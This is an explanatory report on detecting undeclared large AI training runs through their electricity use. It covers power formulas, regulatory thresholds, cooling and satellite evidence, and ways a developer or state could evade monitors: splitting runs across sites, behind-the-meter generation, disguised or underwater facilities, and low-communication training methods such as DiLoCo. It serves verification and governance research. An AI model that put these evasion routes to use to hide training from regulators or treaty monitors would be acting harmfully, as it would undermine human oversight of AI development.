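# Evading electricity-based detection of large AI training runs

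## Why electricity can reveal a training run, and where the argument can fail

Electricity-based detection is a proposed way of finding large AI training runs that their operators have not declared. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. Chips process a large body of data and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Researchers measure the size of a run in FLOP (floating-point operations), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the most powerful systems of 2024 at roughly 10^25 FLOP. An ordinary computer would take far too long to do this much arithmetic, so developers run thousands of AI chips in parallel. The usual yardstick for these chips is Nvidia's H100. A site with the computing capacity of 1,000 H100s has 1,000 H100-equivalents,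 whatever chips it holds.

Each chip uses electricity whenever it is running, and nearly all of it ends up as heat. Power is the rate at which electricity is used, measured in kilowatts (kW), megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW). Energy is power multiplied by time, so a site that draws 10 MW for a day uses 240 megawatt-hours. The power a site draws determines how large its wires, transformers and cooling plant must be, while its fuel needs and electricity bill depend on the energy it uses.

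Thousands of chips are hard to copy or hide, unlike data and algorithms. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a UN Scientific Advisory Board brief on how states could check claims about AI, gives this as one reason to build verification around computing hardware. Electricity use is one sign that such hardware is present.

A monitor, meaning anyone looking for undeclared runs (such as a regulator, treaty body or foreign government), could look for signs of heavy electricity use in several places. Utilities record what they sell to each customer, and grid operators record load and requests for new connections. A large site also needs a substation, where transformers step high-voltage power down to a level the site can use, and it may need its own transmission line or power plant. It needs cooling equipment too, and satellites can detect the heat that large sites give off. *An International Agreement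 to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) compares the 700 watts used by a single H100 to the power use of an average American home, and that of a data center with hundreds of thousands of chips to a small city's.

Only some of this evidence requires the cooperation of the country concerned. Wasil and colleagues list energy monitoring among national technical means, a state's own tools for watching another state without its consent. They mention both grid data obtained by spies and devices that measure activity on the grid. They also cite a precedent from outside AI, in which economists compared China's electricity consumption with its reported growth and argued from the gap that the official growth figures were too high.

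### How much power a run draws

A short formula connects the size of a run to its power draw:

average power = (training FLOP × power per chip) ÷ (chip speed × utilization × duration)

Utilization is the share of a chip's top speed that the training run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. The formula calculates how many chips the run needs to finish on time, then multiplies that number by the power each chip draws.

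An H100 has a top speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second, so at 40% utilization it completes about 4 × 10^14. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds. Finishing it in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, requires about 32,000 chips. At 1.3 kW per chip, including its share of the power for servers, networking and cooling, the site draws about 42 MW and uses about 91 gigawatt-hours (GWh) over the 90 days.

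The 1.3 kW is in line with other estimates. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts a data center of 5,000 H100s at about 6 MW, or 1.2 kW per chip. Estimates of chip speed and utilization vary more. The completion times that Scher and colleagues calculate for their draft treaty imply that each H100-equivalent performs 10^15 FLOP per second, two and a half times the rate above. At that rate, the same run needs about 13,000 chips and 17 MW. Even when no one is hiding anything, an estimate of a run's power draw can be off by a factor of two or three.

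Newer chips reduce the power needed for a given training run. A new chip usually draws more power than an H100, but its speed increases by more than its power draw. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that performance per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year. If that trend holds, a run that needs 42 MW on H100s would need about 26 MW on chips one year newer, 16 MW on chips two years newer and 10 MW on chips three years newer. These projections use an average, and a particular chip may do better or worse.

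So with each generation of hardware, it gets harder to find every run above a fixed threshold, such as 10^26 FLOP, by its power use. The largest runs, however, are getting easier to find. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that the computing resources for training frontier models have doubled roughly every six months over the past decade, or quadrupled every year. After dividing by the 1.6-fold annual gain in efficiency, the power these runs draw grows about two and a half times a year, if they take the same time as before.

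Algorithmic efficiency also improves about threefold a year, according to an estimate cited by Scher and Thiergart, so a model of given ability takes about a third of the FLOP a year later. This does not change the power draw of a 10^26 run, but it lets smaller runs, which draw less power, reach the abilities a rule-maker worried about when choosing 10^26. Together, the two trends would cut the power needed to reach a fixed level of ability nearly fivefold a year.

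### The four premises of the detection argument

For electricity to expose a hidden run, four things have to be true:

1. The run draws a lot of power in one place.
2. Someone other than the operator can observe that power draw.
3. The observer can tell that the load is AI training.
4. The observer learns this in time to act.

The argument needs all four premises to hold, so an evader has to break only one. The argument can therefore be weak even if each premise is plausible. If each premise held independently in four cases out of five, for example, all four would hold in about 41% of cases. That figure is illustrative, since the premises are not independent and a site that draws more power is usually both easier to observe and harder to explain away.

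Premise 1 follows from the formula as long as the developer keeps the chips together and wants the model soon. It can fail if the developer splits the run across many sites, because the total stays at 42 MW or more but no single site draws that much. It can also fail if the developer trains more slowly. Taking twice as long requires half the chips and half the power, with total energy unchanged. Even a single site drawing 42 MW is less unusual than it sounds. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2023 estimate of about 500 data centers worldwide with a capacity above 10 MW, and companies have built many more since.

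How far premise 2 holds depends on who the monitor is. A domestic regulator can ask the utility, but a foreign government usually has to rely on what it can see from outside or what the host state chooses to share. Three methods of hiding a run can defeat this premise. A developer can generate power on its own side of the utility meter (behind-the-meter generation), so that the utility records no sale. Wasil and colleagues describe the extreme case, a data center inside a power plant. A state that controls the grid can withhold or falsify the grid's records. A developer can also move the run to another country, where the local utility sees the load but has no obligation to report it to the monitor. The UN Scientific Advisory Board mentions a similar method, renting data center capacity in other jurisdictions to evade checks that depend on the hardware's location.

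Scher and colleagues argue that states could share electricity data more readily than most intelligence because it is less sensitive. That seems right for a state with nothing to hide, but it helps little when the state is running the project itself.

Premise 3 is about identification. Aluminium smelters and desalination plants draw as much power as large AI sites, so a developer can try to pass an AI site off as something else. It could also pose as an ordinary data center, since most data centers have historically done other work. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that over 80% of data center power went to non-AI uses, though that share has surely fallen since. Alternatively, a developer can train inside a large cloud fleet. The monitor then knows that the building is full of AI chips, but cannot tell a forbidden run from the inference (the use of finished models to answer requests)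 that the same chips do for paying customers.

Wasil and colleagues ask for warning signs that are both early and reliable, a standard whose use in arms control they trace to a 1946 American report on atomic energy. By "early" they mean before a violator has gained any meaningful advantage, which is premise 4. How demanding this is depends on the threshold. A 90-day run leaves time for a monthly electricity bill to arrive and for someone to question it, but smaller runs on big sites do not. Scher and colleagues calculate that 100,000 H100-equivalents would pass 10^24 FLOP in under three hours, 10,000 in a little over a day and 1,000 in about twelve days. Their draft treaty gives a government five days to clarify another party's concern, and the 10,000-chip site could complete four such runs in that time.

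None of the seven methods above aims mainly at premise 4, though foreign jurisdictions and state-controlled records both add delay. Slowing the run down helps the monitor here. The best protection for premise 4 is that large sites take a long time to build. The substation and power connection have to exist before the chips can start, so watching construction may give a monitor months of warning that watching only the meter would not.

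Evading detection by breaking one of the premises can create other evidence. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat satellite images and inspections of suspect sites as only supplementary methods, because a determined state could evade them. But they add that the effort to do so may alert monitors in other ways. For example, a state that hides a data center under water may have to hire one of the few firms that know how to build one, and the firm's employees might talk. The four premises therefore cover only what electricity can reveal by itself, which is just part of a monitor's chance of finding out.

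### The rules that a hidden run might breach

Whether an undeclared training run breaks any rule depends on its size and location. Two laws in force apply above a threshold of training compute, and one detailed treaty proposal would set a much lower threshold.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. The Act allows such training, but the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model and reduce its risks, and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025.

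California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), passed in 2025, applies above 10^26 FLOP. A year later, the state was still deciding how to implement it, and Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect those decisions to matter well beyond California. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), the law requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Moses also notes that developers themselves write most of what they disclose. A developer who concealed a run altogether would therefore withhold the information the law depends on.

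American rules on frontier AI are still changing. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have also enacted laws. In November 2026 California published recommendations for further legislation, including safety standards and continuing oversight of developers, according to Varona's *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (2026). In Congress, the pending FRONTIER Act uses the same 10^26 threshold and would stop states from imposing their own requirements for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). One of the bill's two sponsors wants to preserve state laws that are more protective. SB 53 remains in force for now. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists an executive order, a policy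 framework and a proposed agency statement among the main attempts to override state AI laws, but it lists no statute.

A treaty drafted in 2025 by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organization that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, would ban outright any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need an advance report and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, would have to be at a site its government has declared to the treaty body. Training some existing models took more than the 10^24 limit, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. No state has adopted the draft, and Scher and colleagues say that the political will is missing.

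Put through the power formula, with the same H100s, utilization and 90 days as before, the thresholds look like this:

| Rule | Threshold | H100s needed | Average power | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | 42 MW | In force |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 | 4.2 MW | In force |
| Draft treaty, training ban | 10^24 FLOP | 320 | 0.42 MW | Proposal only |
| Draft treaty, declaration of clusters | 16 H100-equivalents | 16 | about 0.02 MW | Proposal only |

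Power monitoring is least useful for enforcing the strictest rules. Scher and colleagues rate it as useful only for clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, which draw about 13 MW. For smaller clusters they give it no role and rely on sales records, inspections, informants and the policing of smuggling. By their figures, a 1,000-chip cluster could finish a banned run in under two weeks but is too small to be detected by its electricity use.

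### Finding a site and proving a run

Detecting a computing site is different from detecting a training run. Wasil and colleagues treat unauthorized data centers and unauthorized training as separate violations. Baker and colleagues similarly divide the search for undeclared computing into accounting for the use of data centers the monitor knows about and making sure that no hidden ones exist. Electricity data helps mostly with finding hidden sites. An unexplained 40 MW load is a reason to send an inspector, who will know within minutes whether the building is a data center or an aluminium smelter.

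It is harder to determine what the chips have been doing. Wasil and colleagues think that a monitor could convert a reasonably accurate energy reading into a rough count of FLOP, but they warn that coarse measurements may catch only large violations. For example, suppose a monitor knows that a site drew 42 MW for 90 days. If the chips are H100s running at 40% utilization, the total is 10^26 FLOP. If they are two years newer and run at 50%, it is about 3 × 10^26. If they are H100s at 30% and a quarter of the power goes to ordinary servers, it is under 6 × 10^25. The same reading is therefore consistent with totals above and below California's threshold, and all three estimates assume that the chips were training a single model throughout.

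The same calculation is more useful for ruling out training runs. A site that drew 4 MW over those 90 days could not have completed a 10^26 run by itself, even with chips three years newer than the H100 and good utilization. It could still have contributed to a run split among many sites.

Scher and Thiergart expect that telling training from inference by a closer look at power draw would be difficult against a state that is trying to deceive. They think it feasible within about two years, though, if inspectors get temporary access to the operator's code to learn what each kind of work looks like on that hardware. Baker and colleagues see some value in sorting workloads by power draw, but judge the information too coarse to settle whether a specific forbidden activity took place. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes the same limit even for tamper-detecting meters attached to the chips,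 which can verify energy use over time but not the content of the computation. These assessments all concern instruments inside a facility that has let the monitor in, and a meter at the substation gives much less information.

Meters inside the building can also support what Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. The operator declares all the work its chips have done, the monitor re-runs samples of that work to check the declaration, and power readings help show whether the declared jobs add up to the total the site could have performed. A large unexplained remainder is evidence of an undeclared run. The method needs sensors, trusted computers for the re-runs and an operator who cooperates. Baker and colleagues say parts of the technology do not exist yet.

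Finding a site does not prove that a training run took place there, and how much this matters depends on how the rule is written. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, an undeclared cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents is itself a violation, so a monitor who finds the chips need not show what they computed. The EU AI Act and SB 53 place duties on models and developers, so owning 32,000 chips breaches neither law. A monitor who found those chips through their electricity use would still need logs, code or staff testimony to show that a run had crossed the legal threshold.

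## How the difficulty of hiding grows with power draw

As a site draws more power, fewer innocent sites resemble it, and more of its equipment has to stand outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. It also takes more land, money and workers to build. These changes are uneven, and one of the biggest comes at around 10 MW, where the cooling equipment stops looking like that of an ordinary commercial building.

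### From two server racks to a small city

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require governments to declare clusters of more than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s draw about 20 kW, as much as two ordinary server racks, based on figures in Epoch AI's guide *What you need to know about AI data centers*. The chips fit into two servers, which a couple of technicians could install in the back room of an office without changing anything outside the building. The load would not stand out in a utility's records. However, the site could do little computation, and at 40% utilization it would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

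*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) identifies the size at which each detection method stops working. It finds that a 100 kW site fits in a 12-meter container and uses the same type of cooling unit as 43% of American commercial buildings. Millions of businesses in the United States have a similar load.

A 1 MW site, which can power about 770 H100s including all overheads, needs air-cooled chillers. These are long boxes with fans that stand on the roof or on a concrete pad, and hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have them too. Koopmanschap and Barten found no count of data centers at this size. They conclude from older estimates for larger and smaller sites that the world has between 1,325 and 30,000 data centers above 1 MW.

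A 10 MW site, with about 7,700 H100s, typically has cooling towers or a large chiller plant. Cooling towers are only economical above 5 to 10 MW, and they normally stand next to big buildings. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 43% of American commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have one, compared with 3% of smaller buildings. A 10 MW AI site can fit into 2,000 square meters, so its cooling equipment looks too big for the building. The electricity load is less unusual. Paper mills, chemical plants, chip factories, large hospital campuses and cryptocurrency mines also draw 10 MW around the clock. The American government has identified 137 of these cryptocurrency mines, with an average capacity of 75 MW.

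Pilz and Heim's estimate of about 500 data centers above 10 MW dates from 2023. They gave a range of 335 to 1,325 and thought even that was probably too low. Newer counts use other categories. CRN's *Hyperscale Data Centers Hit 1,300* reports about 1,300 large data centers run by the biggest cloud companies, and Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity* lists almost 800 more in the pipeline. ABI Research's *Top 25 Largest Data Center Companies in the United States* counts 2,396 American data centers of all kinds in 2025. Their combined load is 17.2 GW, an average of 7.2 MW each, so at most 1,720 of them could have drawn more than 10 MW. A reasonable but rough guess for 2026 is around 2,000 data centers above 10 MW worldwide.

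At 100 MW, or about 77,000 H100s, the only similar loads left are large factories, the biggest cryptocurrency mines and other large data centers. One data center of this size in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, covers 100,000 square meters, or about 14 soccer fields. Epoch AI considers $30 billion per gigawatt typical, so a 100 MW site costs about $3 billion.

A 1 GW site uses about as much electricity as Seattle. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which is planned to reach that scale, occupies 875 acres (3.5 square kilometers) and will cost about $32 billion, according to Epoch AI. About 3,000 people were working there in July 2025. If the workforce scales with power, a 100 MW site would need a few hundred workers. In late 2026 Epoch AI listed only four computing sites in the world above 500 MW of IT power, the power available to the computers, excluding cooling and other overheads. The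 largest, Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, had 1,037 MW.

Ten times the power allows a training run ten times larger in the same time. With H100s at 40% utilization, a 38-day run reaches 10^24 FLOP at 1 MW, 10^25 at 10 MW, 10^26 at 100 MW and 10^27 at 1 GW. A developer could therefore reach the draft treaty's limit in 38 days at a site that draws about as much power as a hospital or supermarket. Crossing California's threshold in the same time would take a site that draws as much as a large factory.

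### Why cooling equipment reveals a site's size

A data center turns nearly all the electricity it draws into heat, because computing stores almost none of the energy it uses and the equipment moves only air and water. The heat has to leave as fast as the electricity arrives, or the chips overheat and shut down.

In a modern AI data center, liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and passes its heat to a water loop, which has to release it outdoors. A cooling tower does this by evaporating some of the water. Each kilogram evaporated carries away about 2.4 megajoules, so a 42 MW site that relied only on evaporation would lose about 1,500 tonnes of water a day. The alternative is an air-cooled chiller, which uses much less water but needs rows of fans to blow air over its coils.

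The size of a data center's outdoor cooling equipment depends on how much heat the data center produces, so an analyst can estimate the power draw from the equipment's size. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers do this for their public survey of AI data centers.

Analysts first find a site, usually through news reports, company announcements, databases or social media. If they know only the county, they search satellite images for freshly cleared land and familiar building designs. They found an Amazon site in Madison County, Mississippi, this way, after the *New York Times* had alerted them to Amazon data centers in the state. To tell a data center from a warehouse or factory, they look for cooling units, rows of backup generators and a substation.

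Next they count the cooling units and measure their fans. A statistical model, based on the specifications of hundreds of products, converts these measurements into cooling capacity. Then:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from equipment other than the computers. To get the power capacity of the whole site, the researchers multiply IT power by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and by 1.4 for others. Permits provide a check, since a developer usually has to tell the local authority the number and size of the backup generators it will install.

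A cooling unit can remove between half and twice as much heat as the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. In practice, the errors have been smaller. For a Google building in Omaha with seven cooling towers, the model gave 210.5 MW, almost exactly the capacity in the permit. Epoch AI estimates that its figures for IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. Misidentifying the equipment can cause larger errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the researchers first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated an implausible 1.5 GW for one building.

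Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, says in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that the team estimates a site's power from its cooling because it often has little other information. But this method measures capacity, and average use is typically only 60–80% of capacity. It also doesn't show who is using the chips or for what.

### What the survey leaves out

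The survey began in November 2025 with 13 American sites. Epoch AI estimated in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) that these sites accounted for about 15% of all AI computing capacity delivered to customers. A year later, the survey covered 96 sites with a total power capacity of 19.6 GW. Epoch AI estimated that on November 6, 2026, the survey covered 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%.

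The other 55% may be missing for reasons other than hiding. The researchers look mainly for large sites, have focused on the United States and leave out most data centers that opened before 2024. They expect that many sites under 100 MW are missing, and some places don't put permits online. The increase from 15% to 45% in a year came with a wider search, and there is no sign that anyone had been trying to hide the newly added sites.

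Chip sales give a better idea of how much could be hidden. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, public information links 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to the company that owns them. Of the rest, 1.1 million are in China and 3.4 million belong to a mix of small known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough ceiling on the largest possible hidden cluster. This ceiling is very high, since a million H100s would draw 1.3 GW and the missing chips are surely spread among many owners.

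### What satellite images showed in Ajman and Memphis

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of two large sites with earlier statements about them by their owners and local utilities.

The first is the 100 MW site in Ajman. Its builder, Khazna, announced on October 15, 2024 that work had begun, and a free satellite image from the previous day shows a marked-out perimeter and disturbed ground. In April 2025 Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and what appears to be the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna had also promised to have the site running by the third quarter of 2025, which the images showed was unrealistic. It later gave December 2026 as the completion date for the first phase.

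The most interesting image for a monitor looking for hidden sites is from May 2024, five months before the announcement. It shows two fenced construction yards and some storage units. An analyst who did not already know about the project could not have told from this image that the site would become a data center.

The second site is Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, where xAI has about 200,000 AI chips. The images show three substations, cooling towers, air-cooled chillers, gas turbines and backup generators. The local utility had published capacities of 8 MW and 150 MW for two of the substations. The third is about the same size as the 150 MW one, which suggested that it has the same capacity, and a utility announcement supported this. A separate estimate based on the cooling equipment gave 200 to 500 MW for the whole site, compared with a published figure of 300 MW.

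In both cases the analyst already knew where to look. The federation says satellite images are poorly suited to finding unknown data centers, because even very large ones can look too generic. The images also cannot show the chips, how fast the fans are turning or what the computers are doing. Once construction ends, there may be little to see except parked cars. The Memphis estimates relied on information from the utility, which the operator of a hidden site would try to keep secret.

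### What thermal imaging can add

Wasil and colleagues consider infrared images particularly promising for finding concealed data centers because chips give off so much heat. These images can also help show whether a completed site is running. In March 2026, the company SatVu launched a satellite that can resolve details of 3.5 meters. The Federation of American Scientists expects this to be enough to see useful features of buildings, but leaves testing thermal images to future research. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* claims that the company's images can reveal when a data center goes live, but this is advertising and concerns customers monitoring sites they already know about.

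Thermal images have physical limits. An infrared camera records how warm surfaces are, not how much heat leaves the site. A cooling tower carries away much of its heat in water vapor, and wind quickly disperses warm air. An operator can also make the heat less conspicuous by spreading it over a larger area. Clouds block the view. Even a clear image of a hot building does not identify it as a data center, since smelters and chemical plants are hot too.

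Heat is even harder to detect when it is released into water. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could hide 100,000 H100s on the seabed. The chips, servers and networking would need about 150 MW. Existing undersea cables can deliver that much power, and the sea would provide ample cooling. A thermal camera would probably not detect the site unless the water was shallow and calm.

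Maintenance is the harder problem. Teague and colleagues cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, which suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Many common faults require someone to replug or clean a cable, which nobody can do inside a sealed capsule. A state could install a lot of spare equipment instead, but this would raise costs and cause long delays.

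Construction would also attract attention. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which require similar pressure hulls, and perhaps 20 to 30 ships can lay the power cables. A monitor could watch these shipyards and cable ships even if it was unlikely to spot the finished site. Teague and colleagues think underground sites and disguised industrial buildings are more likely hiding places.

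### How many false alarms a search produces

Koopmanschap and Barten cite Joshua Clymer's computer program, which searches satellite images for data centers. It found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. The sample was small, but the result suggests that a monitor can spot large sites without special effort. The monitor still has to work out which of them hosts an undeclared run.

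Suppose there is exactly one such run, and the monitor can test every data center above a certain size, perhaps by combining electricity records, satellite images and permits. The test flags the hidden run 90% of the time, but it also flags 5% of innocent sites. The numbers of innocent sites below are round assumptions. The first is the guess above, and the last allows for sites that Epoch AI has not yet covered.

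| Size of sites searched | Innocent sites | False alarms | Chance that a flagged site has the hidden run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10 MW | 2,000 | 100 | 0.9% |
| Above 100 MW | 200 | 10 | 8% |
| Above 500 MW | 20 | 1 | 47% |

The test is equally accurate in all three rows. At 10 MW, the monitor would have to investigate about 100 innocent sites to have a 90% chance of finding the run, while at 500 MW it has about two sites to check. A government could investigate 100 sites at home, but abroad that might mean 100 separate demands for inspections, and few states would accept many of those.

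A second test that is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently would cut the false alarms at 10 MW from 100 to 5 and raise a flagged site's chance of being the right one to 14%. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining satellite images with power data for this reason. But both tests may miss a data center well disguised as a factory, because it would look like one and have a plausible reason for its electricity use.

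The table is also optimistic because it leaves out factories and cryptocurrency mines and assumes that hidden runs are as easy to flag at 10 MW as at 500 MW. It also assumes that a hidden run exists. If the monitor thinks there is only a 10% chance that one exists, the chance that a flagged site above 500 MW is hosting one falls from 47% to about 8%.

### Can anyone hide a frontier-scale site?

Several writers argue that the largest AI sites are too big to hide. Epoch AI points to their extensive cooling systems and the thousands of construction workers, some of whom might talk. It concludes that a project on this scale would be much harder to keep secret than the Manhattan Project. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay about a proposed deal between the United States and China to control AI chips, says giant data centers are hard to hide because they are as big as small cities and use as much electricity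 as power plants produce.

A 1 GW site seems very hard to hide. A 3.5-square-kilometer complex that uses as much electricity as Seattle has no ordinary explanation. A monitor also has time to ask about it, since the sites Epoch AI tracked took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW. The owner might still lie about the site's purpose, but could not plausibly deny that it exists.

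The claim that data centers are hard to hide is weaker at around 100 MW. Most of the evidence comes from companies that made no effort to hide their sites and had often announced them. Even some of these sites are hard to recognize. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to conceal 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. They also say that nobody has studied deliberate concealment in much depth.

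*Introducing Plan A* cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. That would leave about 300,000 of the 20.2 million chips untracked, which would draw about 390 MW if they were all H100s in one place. The estimate is uncertain, as *Additional research for Plan A* says that the team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that their modeling could be much improved.

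### Better chips and bigger runs

Under the efficiency trend described earlier, a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP would need 42 MW on H100s but only 10 MW on chips three years newer. A developer would have to hide a 42 MW run among several hundred large sites, but could hide a 10 MW run among about 2,000 data centers and many factories. Chips another two years newer would cut the power needed to 4 MW, which is too little to require cooling towers.

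Not every developer benefits fully from this trend. Epoch AI's figures for Colossus 2, Abilene and Microsoft's Atlanta site, which mainly use recent Nvidia chips, imply 0.81 to 0.85 kW of IT power per H100-equivalent. The figure for Amazon's New Carlisle site, which uses Amazon's own chips, is 1.27 kW, or about 50% more. A developer who relies on old or smuggled chips may also need more power than the trend suggests. The newest chips usually need liquid cooling, and a 10 MW site still has to release 10 MW of heat outdoors.

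The largest training runs are drawing more power. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train frontier models grows about fivefold a year. Even with better chips, the power needed for training would then roughly triple each year, slightly faster than the UN Scientific Advisory Board's figures implied. The largest data centers have also grown, from about 100,000 H100-equivalents in mid-2024 to 1.1 million at Colossus 2 by late 2026.

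As large AI sites grow, a training run at a fixed compute threshold takes up a smaller share of their capacity. A 10^26 FLOP run spread over 90 days would use only about 3% of Colossus 2. The same run would take less than three days if it used the whole site.

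## Splitting a run across many sites

Splitting a training run across several sites undermines the first premise of the detection argument, that the run draws a lot of power in one place. Total power use stays the same or, more often, rises, but each site draws only part of it. How well this hides the run depends on how much power each site draws. A few linked data centers that each draw hundreds of megawatts would all remain conspicuous. But if the developer spreads the chips over hundreds or thousands of small sites, or nodes, that each draw about as much as two server racks, a monitor watching electricity use would notice none of them.

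*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes distributed training, in which one organization coordinates the work across distant sites, from decentralized training, in which a community pools its chips and nobody is in charge. A hidden run would almost certainly be distributed, since a developer hiding a run can't invite volunteers. Most experiments with small nodes, however, have come from community projects, whose limits partly reflect how many volunteers they can attract.

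### Linking a few large data centers

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a company could carry out a 10 GW training run without a 10 GW site. The design puts 23 data centers next to gas-fired power plants in the eastern United States and links them with 4,800 km of fiber-optic cable. Each plant has 300 to 800 MW to spare because it runs mainly when demand peaks. The one with the most spare capacity, in Maryland, generates only about 2% of what it could in a year. The sites would hold 3.7 million chips and could complete 5 × 10^28 FLOP in about 100 days. That is 100 times the compute used to train xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run Epoch AI knew of at the time.

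Each site would hold a copy of the model and process its share of every batch of training data. The sites would then exchange and average their gradients (the weight adjustments each has calculated) before starting the next batch. A batch would take about five seconds and an exchange less than a quarter of a second, so the run would last at most 5% longer than at a single site. The links would need to carry 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a modern transatlantic cable, but they would add less than 1% to the cost of building the data centers.

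This design is attractive because it avoids the shortage of power at any one location. No American power plant has a capacity of 10 GW, and the country's biggest transmission corridors carry only 6 to 7 GW over long distances. Utilities hesitate to build that much capacity for one customer who might go bankrupt, and requests to connect more than 200 MW already take over 55 months. Smaller sites in different regions can use capacity that already exists.

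But the design does little to hide the run. The smallest of the 23 sites would draw about 300 MW, seven times the draw of an entire 10^26 FLOP run on H100s over 90 days. A monitor could also notice the construction of 23 large sites and the cable trenches between them. Idle power plants would start running around the clock, and the change would later appear in the public data on each plant's generation that Epoch AI used to find them.

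Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power, make a similar argument in the Transformer article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. They say that each site would still be too big to keep secret, that the fiber construction would be easy to track, and that only about a dozen companies own enough data centers for a frontier run. Kryś and colleagues mention that a developer could avoid the construction by using the large amounts of unused fiber already under the United States, though it would still need the data centers.

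Training across several large sites is also ordinary practice. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby buildings, and Nvidia has tested a model with 340 billion weights on two data centers 1,000 km apart. Finding several linked data centers is therefore not suspicious in itself.

### How groups of chips can train with little communication

Small nodes in ordinary buildings can't have dedicated cables, and a normal internet connection is far too slow for an exchange after every batch. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that at a typical household upload speed of 60 megabits per second, one exchange for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take about eight days, and the whole run would take about 5,000 years.

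Low-communication training solves much of this problem by making the exchanges rarer and smaller. The simplest version is local SGD, which Sebastian Stich analyzed in 2018. It is a variant of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic procedure for adjusting a model's weights. Every group of chips starts with the same weights and trains alone for H steps on its own share of the data. The groups then average their weights and start again from the result. If H is 100, they communicate a hundredth as often as they would if they averaged after every step.

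In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), which changes what happens at the end of each round. The groups first calculate how far they have moved on average:

average change = sum over all groups of (starting weights − weights after H steps) ÷ number of groups

Local SGD subtracts this average from the starting weights, which gives the same result as averaging the groups' weights. DiLoCo instead treats the average change as a gradient and passes it to a second optimizer, a procedure that decides how to adjust the weights. This optimizer uses momentum, so each update partly follows the direction of earlier rounds. Momentum greatly improves the model, and Douillard's team could train for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of performance.

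DiLoCo reduces the total amount of data that the groups send, but they still send it all at once while their chips sit idle. Streaming DiLoCo, published in 2025, divides the weights into fragments and exchanges them at different times while the chips keep training. It also sends the data in a lower-precision number format. Together, these changes cut the bandwidth needed about a hundredfold compared with exchanging everything after every step.

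All the groups still had to keep pace with one another, so a fault in one could stop the run. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. A central program collects fragments from whichever groups are ready and sends back the updated weights. A group that fails catches up later. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, eight decoupled groups spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for conventional training that could drop faulty chips and carry on.

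The method also works with chips of different generations and with groups that join for only part of the run. A monitor could therefore no longer stop a hidden run by closing one site.

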